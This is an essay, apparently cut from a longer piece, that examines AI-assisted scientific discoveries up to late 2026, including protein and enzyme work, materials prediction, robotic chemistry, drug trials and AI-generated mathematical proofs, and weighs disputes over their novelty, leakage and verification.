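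Mestre had also used Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work and was not claiming it had done so deliberately. He thinks his material might have reached the model through training, but finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest.

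Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first statement doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Outsiders can't check the rest without seeing the training data. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) presents the dispute as casting doubt on the company's claim that its AI made the discovery independently, much as mathematicians had doubted a claim by OpenAI.

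If Mestre's drafts had reached the model, this would be the kind of leakage that spoils a backtest. The experiment with seven models is some evidence that Claude didn't need the drafts, because it shows that the models can find the repeats when given the DNA. But it doesn't explain why an agent looked at that enzyme. Mestre's other explanation is easier to support. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background know that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a partner and an RNA, which makes these enzymes a good place to look.

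Other researchers were also close to the result. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported using a model trained only on DNA to find similar arrays next to a different family of enzymes. So even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, the AI found faster what people could also have found. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the same analysis.

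### Hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin

Claude started from sequences, whereas Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, start mainly from papers. *Nature* published papers on both systems in 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist as several AI agents that generate hypotheses, debate them and develop the better ones over many rounds.

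The best-known result from Google's Co-Scientist concerns how genes travel between bacteria. Some pieces of bacterial DNA can build a protein shell around themselves but can't make the tail that a phage uses to inject DNA into a cell. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how nearly identical pieces had ended up in different species of bacteria, when most phages infect only one. After years of work, they found that the shells can pick up tails from different phages, and that the tail determines which species the DNA can enter. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist, and within two days it produced a list of hypotheses with theirs at the top. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

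Much of the answer was already in print. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the background material for Co-Scientist included a 2023 paper by the same team, whose title said that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails in order to spread. At the time, the researchers thought that the shells could take tails only from a phage in the same cell. They had missed that shells can also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés said that everything had been published, but in different pieces, and that the system had put them together. *New Scientist* suggested that Co-Scientist might have done this partly by overlooking the apparent restriction that had misled the researchers.

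That would still be useful, since people often fail to drop a wrong assumption. But Penadés had supplied a well-posed question that he knew had a good answer, along with one of the most relevant papers. The experiment therefore resembles a backtest in which little of the answer leaked but the system received a strong hint. It doesn't show how often Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis is wrong when nobody already knows the answer.

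Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist, an AI system, for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Specialists picked some of its suggestions to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Several stopped the cells from growing at concentrations that a patient might tolerate, including binimetinib, a melanoma drug, and KIRA6, a laboratory compound that, as far as the researchers knew, no one had tried against this cancer. The tests were prospective, but they were done only in cells, and many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish do nothing useful in people. Because specialists chose which suggestions to test, it is also hard to say how much of the success was due to the AI.

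FutureHouse's scientists chose dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old people, as the disease for Robin to work on. Robin read the literature and proposed helping the cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, which they normally do by swallowing it. It suggested drugs that might increase the swallowing, people tested them on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the results. One compound that worked blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed an experiment to find out why it worked, and suggested more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, blocks the same enzyme and worked better than the first compound. Doctors in Japan already prescribe it as eye drops for glaucoma.

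This is close to Swanson's method, with the clearing of waste as the link between ripasudil and macular degeneration. It has the same weakness, because doctors don't know whether making these cells swallow more waste would slow the loss of sight, and tests on cells can't show whether it would. Other scientists had already linked the ROCK enzyme to macular degeneration, so the suggestion was more a new combination than a new idea. Unlike Swanson, Robin used the results of experiments on its first set of suggestions to produce a second.

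### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. The program swapped some of the elements in known crystals for others and used a neural network to estimate the energy of each resulting crystal. It checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations, trained the network on the results and repeated the process.

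A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compound AB has an energy of −0.90 electronvolts per atom. It could break up into equal amounts of A₃B and AB₃, which together contain as much A as B. If each of those has an energy of −0.80, AB is stable because the mixture has higher energy. If someone then discovers A₂B and AB₂ with energies of −0.95, AB is no longer stable, because it can lower its energy by turning into those. The list of 2.2 million crystals shrank because many of them could break up into others on the list, although all were stable compared with previously known substances.

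DeepMind reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals it had predicted. This is good evidence for the energy calculations, but weaker evidence for the value of the remaining crystals. In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. They also objected to calling a compound a material before anyone has shown that it is useful.

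A related paper described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley built to make predicted crystals. People gave it a list of targets. Programs trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software compared X-ray patterns of the products with the expected patterns. The paper reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, but a later account in IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* gives 36 of 57.

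The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, with several colleagues, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Their main objection was that the predictions assumed perfectly ordered crystals, in which two metals might alternate like the squares on a chessboard. In many real crystals the metals are scattered over those places at random, and about two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

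A short calculation shows why heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of places equally and at random, this lowers the crystal's free energy, which determines what is stable at a given temperature, by

k × T × ln 2

for each place, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. In a furnace at 1,200 K this comes to about 0.07 electronvolts. An ordered arrangement whose energy is lower by 0.03 per place would win in a calculation at absolute zero and lose in the furnace. GNoME's calculations also ignored temperature. The two versions have similar X-ray patterns, so software that knows only the ordered one can easily report a success.

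Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but said the aim was to show what a laboratory could do on its own. In one sense, the robots did make most of what they tried to make, but the lab failed to recognise what it was. A superintelligence would probably allow for disorder, as Palgrave and Schoop did, so the episode is better evidence about how to count discoveries than about the limits of AI. The number of predicted crystals, like the number of papers, is a poor measure of discovery.

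### A reaction from Gemini and Molecule.one

The most complete case so far of an AI choosing its own problem comes from chemistry. On 2 October 2026, Google and the Polish start-up Molecule.one connected the model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, the start-up's chemistry platform, which plans experiments for a robotic laboratory. They asked the system to propose a research direction, roughly as a supervisor would ask a student. They limited the choice to valuable new reagents that could bring about new reactions, and they required the whole procedure to work in a single container, which keeps it cheap.

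Within three days the system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the pieces on either side joined through a bond between two carbon atoms. Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago had already published a method for cutting out a nitrogen in 2021, and UChicago News' *Building molecules like Tinkertoys?* describes how they used it to alter a cancer drug. The AI's contribution was a one-pot route to a type of structure common in drugs. Inc. Russia adds that the route uses a reagent costing less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative.

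Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and human chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later. The results were poor, because the reactions gave some promising intermediate products but did not move the nitrogen. Chemists analysed the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all of the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the AI nor the people had expected.

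Most of the 384 experiments varied the starting compounds but repeated the mistake of combining two clashing ingredients. The useful result came from a successful experiment that the AI had designed without that pair. After the chemists confirmed it by hand, Gemini and Maria planned another round with a replacement ingredient and other changes, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six of seven one-pot reactions gave the intended product. With only seven reactions, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 42 percent to nearly 100 percent.

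By 1 November the team had made 52 compounds, and Inc. Russia reports that 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. This is limited evidence that the 39 are new, because the catalogues list compounds for sale, not everything chemists have made. The evidence for the reaction is stronger, since it worked on many starting compounds in laboratory experiments. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* notes that the team also reported mistakes in how the AI interpreted the papers it cited.

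A superintelligence might have predicted that the ingredients were incompatible, if the relevant chemistry had been published or if it could calculate the reaction. The team thinks more computing power would fix some of the system's faults. But even a brilliant chemist would have wanted to run the reaction. The method came from new experiments guided by the literature, not from searching old data.

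An earlier project by Molecule.one and OpenAI followed the same pattern. OpenAI says the goal was open-ended: to improve a reaction that chemists use in making drugs. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that GPT-5.4 picked an unreliable reaction that links carbon to nitrogen and proposed that a mild oxidant would help. Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent. When chemists repeated some of the reactions by hand, yields rose for 11 of 14 pairs of ingredients. To check the claim of novelty, the company searched a standard chemical database for earlier uses and had four outside chemists review the claim, which is a better check than searching a sales catalogue. The result is a modest but quite believable improvement to a known reaction.

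### Drugs in clinical trials

A drug trial is a harder test than any in the previous cases, because it shows whether patients get better. By December 2026, at least one drug whose molecule came partly from AI had completed Phase 3, the large trials that regulators usually require before approval. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug, a psoriasis treatment called zasocitinib, had succeeded in two such trials and that the company planned to apply for approval.

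It is debatable whether Nimbus Therapeutics' drug against the protein TYK2 counts as an AI drug. Nimbus found the molecule with software from the company Schrödinger, which relies heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning. TYK2 was already a well-known target, and another company had a drug against it on the market in 2022.

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo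 group. But each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the drug works.

An older example fits the claim about pooled literature better than either of these. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI searched a large database of biomedical relationships, much of it extracted from papers, for drugs that might help against COVID-19. They proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, because it might hinder the virus from entering cells and also reduce inflammation. The British RECOVERY trial later tested it in more than 8,000 hospital patients. About 12 percent of those who got it died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of the others. American regulators approved it for COVID-19 in 2022.

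In the case of baricitinib, a connection between separate literatures led to a treatment that saves lives. It is uncertain how much difference the AI made, because doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs and might well have got to baricitinib anyway. The trials also don't confirm the reasoning about entry into cells, because the drug's effect on inflammation could account for the whole benefit.

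### How many fields the cases drew on

The baricitinib finding drew on virology and arthritis research. Robin's hypothesis combined cell biology with two areas of eye medicine, and Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates came from cancer research and pharmacology. All of these specialties belong to biomedicine. AlphaFold combined protein structures with genetic sequences, two kinds of data about the same molecules. The repeat arrays, the bacterial hypothesis, the crystals and the new reaction each came from essentially one field.

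None of the cases connected subjects as far apart as genomics and high-energy physics, the pair in Kohli's example. This may reflect how people have used the systems, since specialists usually set problems from within their own fields. Either way, the successes are mostly evidence for the first condition, not the second.

An example of a wider connection comes from history rather than the sciences. Inc. Russia reports that Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned album of Canadian scenes from 1808. In 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, the Vicomte de Chabot. An important clue was a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution, which pointed to archives that historians of Canada hardly knew. The two halves of the answer were in separate literatures, as Swanson would have predicted.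 Humphries ordered the documents and confirmed the answer with a diary entry from June 1808 in which Chabot describes making one of the drawings.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Data and fields | What the AI did | Best check so far | What critics dispute or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | People | Protein structures and sequences; two neighbouring fields | Predicted shapes | Blind tests against new experiments | Motion, effects of mutations, some confident errors |
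| Repeat arrays (ART) | People chose the enzyme family | Public DNA and protein databases; one field | Noticed the repeats and reported them | Laboratory test showing that cells make the RNAs | Function, priority, amount of human direction |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | People | Papers, including the team's own; one field | Proposed the mechanism | Match with unpublished experiments | How much was already in print |
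| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | People | Papers on cancer and drugs; related fields | Proposed existing drugs | Tests on cells | Effect in patients, role of the experts' selection |
| Robin | People | Papers on cells, eyes and drugs, plus new results; related fields | Proposed drugs and analysed data | Tests on cells | Effect in patients, novelty of the idea |
| GNoME | People | Known crystals and calculations; one field | Predicted stable crystals | Calculations, and 736 crystals that others made | Novelty and usefulness |
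| A-Lab | People | Published recipes and predicted crystals; one field | Planned and ran syntheses | X-ray patterns | Whether any product was new |
| Gemini and Molecule.one | The AI, within limits that people set | Papers and new experiments; one field | Proposed and planned the reaction | Robotic and manual experiments | Novelty of the compounds, industrial value |
| Rentosertib | People chose to look for a drug | Biomedical data; related fields | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase 2 trial with 71 patients | Whether the benefit lasts |
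| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | People | Biomedical literature; related fields | Suggested an existing drug | Large randomised trials and approval | Whether doctors would have tried it anyway |

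## Reported discoveries in mathematics and theoretical physics

Most of the cases in biology and chemistry ended with researchers checking the AI's answer in a laboratory. Mathematics doesn't need that step, and it has no miscalibrated instruments or outdated facts. If unreliable data and slow experiments are what hold AI back in other fields, it should be doing best in mathematics, and in 2026 it was. The results are better evidence of how well machines reason than of how well they find patterns in data, because a proof is a chain of deductions.

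### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician or an AI writes definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof broken into small steps. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician could write the numbers as 2k and 2m, then rewrite their sum as 2(k + m). A small program at the core of Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

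If a proof passes Lean's check, and the code adds no unusual axioms and leaves no gaps, its formal statement is about as certain as anything can be. This largely removes the problem of unreliable grading in Gwern's daydreaming loop, because Lean will reject every bad proof, however many an AI tries.

The proof checker Lean can't verify that a formal statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept it as a disproof. A program looking for the easiest proof is quite likely to find such a slip. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. A successful check also doesn't show that an accompanying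 paper makes the same argument, or that anyone understands the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Under C and D, the flow fails to stay smooth for some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D.

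The main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∇²u + ∇p = f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is the outside force. It is easy to choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the left-hand side and call the result f, but f usually becomes infinite too, so the singularity is built into the force. The proof paper, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a flow in which the separate terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

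The flow contains a spinning column of fluid that spirals inward and gets thinner. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the column's dimensions and speed vary roughly like this, where h is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01:

| Quantity | Varies as |
|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) |
| Speed | τ^(−1/2 − h) |

The column's volume is proportional to the radius squared times the height, or τ^(3/2 − h). Its energy is proportional to the volume times the speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero as τ does. If h is 0.005 and τ falls by a factor of a million, the speed rises about 1,070-fold while the energy falls to about 1/800. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy. The cancellation fails where the column meets the calmer fluid around it, so the construction adds rings of oscillating pulses there. These move momentum within the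 fluid and cancel the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

The result concerns the equations rather than real fluids, which consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. It leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force, which IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* describes as the question that attracts more attention.

OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, when its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They set AI agents to work on all the open ones, giving groups different versions of each problem statement. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used the company's Codex tool to pass the best ideas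 between groups. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check the Lean version. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them much of the mathematical literature, but people decided where to use the computing power.

The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown guesses that cooperation among the 10,000 agents accounted for less than 10 percent of the success, according to IT之家, even though such a group sounds like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Brown thinks the underlying model's ability, and its capacity to keep working for a long time, probably mattered more. Nobody has compared 10,000 agents with 1,000 on the same task, because the experiment would cost too much.

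### The dispute and the proof's standing

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that they had worked on this for nearly a year, using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic and keeping their drafts in Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had chosen its direction after hearing about their work, and whether the drafts had reached its model. He also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had wanted Alpöge left off any joint paper because he works for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations false.

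OpenAI acknowledged that the rumour had prompted its effort and that the pair had solved the forced Euler problem first. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work, though at first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. On 10 September it said an investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result. As in Mestre's dispute with Anthropic, outsiders can't check this without the training data.

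On the day of the announcement, Howlett (2026) wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the proof followed a similar method to the pair's, which builds on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. But by mid-October, according to IT之家, several groups of experts thought the proof used a different method. This makes copying less likely. The rumour was still a useful hint because it suggested that problems of this size could now be solved, even though nobody had in fact solved two of them.

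Most mathematicians think the proof is correct, but few have learned much from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the 166-page paper with the Lean code and found that their arguments differ. For example, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a step at which the paper takes out the fourth power of a function and the code takes out only the square. The code then does not need a published result that the paper relies on. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But the Lean check covers only the code's argument, so people still have to verify the paper's argument by reading it.

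NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains that the Clay Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December 2026, official recognition was therefore about two years away at best. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

### Distances between points and algebraic number theory

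An earlier OpenAI result is a better example of a link between distant specialities. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős did better by making the grid finer. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are separated by five steps along a row or column, or by three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 partners instead of 4, which makes about 6n pairs.

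Adding more partners requires a number that is the sum of two squares in many ways. Number theorists find such numbers with the Gaussian integers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1. In this system 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Combining one factor of each gives:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

The number 65, which is 5 × 13, equals both 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of ways to write the product as a sum of two squares. But the primes get larger, so the grid has to become much finer, and the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow fundamentally faster.

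In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart. The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems whose members need more than two coordinates. A theory from 1960s number theory guarantees that, in suitable sequences, small primes keep factoring in the useful way as the systems grow, so the number of partners can keep pace with the number of points. Projecting the points back onto a flat sheet preserves the unit distances. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote their own explanation of it.

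Nobody could have found this by looking for patterns in drawings, because if δ were 0.01, n^δ would reach 2 only at about 10³⁰ points. The discovery came from knowing a theory from one field and seeing a use for it in another, which Swanson hoped for and Patel complained was missing. It supports the first two of the four conditions within mathematics, since the necessary theory had been in print for decades. The two fields were closer than they look, because Erdős himself had used number theory on the problem. It also helps that all branches of mathematics share the same standard of proof, whereas a medical database and a telescope's records share no such standard.

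### Hundreds of proofs at once

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus searches for proofs by combining language models, which propose arguments, with Lean, which checks them. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the company's AI solved nine open problems posed by Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. Erdős left hundreds of problems of very uneven difficulty, and some had probably received little attention, so experts may not have tried hard to solve all nine.

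In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. IT之家 puts the number of results at about 400. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. If a specialist needed two weeks per manuscript (an invented figure), reading them all would take about 28 years of work. Specialists can use Lean to speed up the checking, but not to judge which results matter.

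AI may already be proving more theorems than people in some parts of mathematics. The Free Press Journal reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, worries that AI is producing answers without the insight that usually helps a field more than the answers do. He also notes that AI companies rarely disclose their models' failed attempts, which often lead to later discoveries. Outsiders also can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

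### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each said that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits on how fast computers can solve a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host wants to know whether any guest list meets all of a set of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays at home, or Cara comes". With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, but clever methods need only about 1.31ⁿ steps. For 100 guests, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ steps instead of about 10³⁰. Under the hypothesis, better methods can't bring the base, 1.31 here, arbitrarily close to 1, so the work in the hardest cases must grow exponentially.

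Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time and can even count the solutions. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper, but one that is still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, says that the two companies' models reached the result independently. That makes a mistake less likely. Reviewers still need to check that the formal definitions of an algorithm and its running time are the standard ones.

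Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review of the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) quotes Impagliazzo as saying he would have preferred the discovery to come from a person "who could explain their thought process". On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that experts had not yet reached a verdict, so the disproof is a serious claim but not yet an established result.

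If the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds up, mathematicians will also have to revisit earlier work. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Many papers in the field prove that if the hypothesis is true, no fast method exists for some other problem. Those theorems would remain valid, but they would no longer rule out a fast method for the other problem. The disproof could have no practical effect. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. If that is right, no computer could ever use it, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

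### From mathematics to physics

Theoretical physics also consists largely of calculation, and AI has found a pattern there. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists predict what happens when gluons collide by calculating amplitudes, numbers whose squares give probabilities. Textbook arguments implied that the simplest part of the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon's spin, relative to its direction of motion, is opposite to the others'. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Alfredo Guevara and colleagues found an exception for gluons whose momenta line up in a special way.

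They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the formulas quickly became enormous. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked it. This resembles symbolic regression, except that the data were exact, so a few cases were enough to suggest the formula. The special alignment can't occur with real momenta in ordinary spacetime, so no collider can test the formula directly. The result is a fact about the theory of gluons, which experiments have confirmed in other ways.

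OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is of the same kind. Another of the Clay Institute's problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. On 10 November five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess its proof of existence said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The proof extends work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the AI did work that people could have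 done. Witten guesses that a proof of the mass gap, for which no such groundwork exists, is still far off.

Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match measurements extremely well. A proof of consistency alone could not have justified that trust, since many consistent theories are false. For example, Hall's slightly altered version of Newton's law was mathematically sound, but the Moon's motion ruled it out.

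No such observations exist for gravity at the smallest scales. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity. He had worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using computing power from OpenAI. IO+ reports that his approach describes gravity in empty space, gives finite answers where calculations normally produce infinities, and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. It also reproduces the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

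Even if every line of the preprint is correct, the theory may not describe the real world. Any quantum theory of gravity has to reproduce Einstein's equations, because they match observations. The entropy formula is a theoretical prediction that nobody has confirmed by measurement. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin, and the radiation that fills space, at 2.7 kelvins, would drown out its glow. String theory and loop quantum gravity, two older rivals, also reproduce the formula in at least some cases, so matching it can't show which theory is right.

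A superintelligence might eliminate many candidate theories of quantum gravity by proving that they are inconsistent, either internally or with known physics. To choose among the rest, it would need a measurement for which they predict different results. Quantum effects on gravity should become strong at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than those of the largest collider, so the superintelligence would have to find a consequence of the theories that can be measured at much lower energies.

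## Whether insight or experiment limits scientific progress

Physicists have several theories of quantum gravity and no measurements that could show which, if any, is right. The fourth condition requires most of science to be in the opposite position, where the necessary measurements already exist but nobody is clever or well-read enough to see what they mean. Economists have found signs that the limits of human minds slow research. But experiments are slow too, and the gain from a superintelligence would depend heavily on how many it had to do one after another.

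### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that as knowledge grows, people have to learn more before they can add to it. They can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower subject, in which case they need to work in teams. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them knew how to turn it into a working chip. The engineer Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

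Jones looked for these responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999:

| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes fields between patents | Down about 6% per decade |

Teams were also larger in fields that build on more earlier work. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones argues that people avoid careers that demand extra years of study for no extra reward, so difficult fields end up with narrower specialists instead of older ones.

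Patents don't give dates of birth, so Jones looked for them by searching a public website for inventors' names and postcodes. He found a unique match for about a quarter of the inventors, who were not a random sample. Cheaper travel and communication may also have made teams larger. But team size rose in all 36 of the technology categories he examined, and other researchers have found that doctorates take longer and that academics write more papers together.

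An AI that had mastered every field would remove this burden almost completely. It could have designed the microprocessor, for example, without having to find a specialist like Faggin. Jones's argument depends on the fact that nobody can simply hand over an education, so every generation has to learn from the beginning. Developers, however, pay to train an AI once and can then copy it as often as they like.

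A superintelligent AI that already knew many fields would remove the burden of knowledge, which is the growing amount researchers must learn before they can discover anything new. But the remaining discoveries might still be hard, because people may have already made the easy ones, a possibility economists call "fishing out". In Jones's model, fishing out and the burden of knowledge slow economic growth in much the same way, so growth figures alone can't show which is the cause.

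### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much growth each researcher produces. (This Jones is Charles, another economist.) They used this ratio:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, so its growth rate has hardly changed. Research effort has grown more than 18-fold. Research productivity in chips, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, has therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was, halving about every ten years over four decades. Bloom and colleagues found sharp declines in research productivity everywhere they looked.

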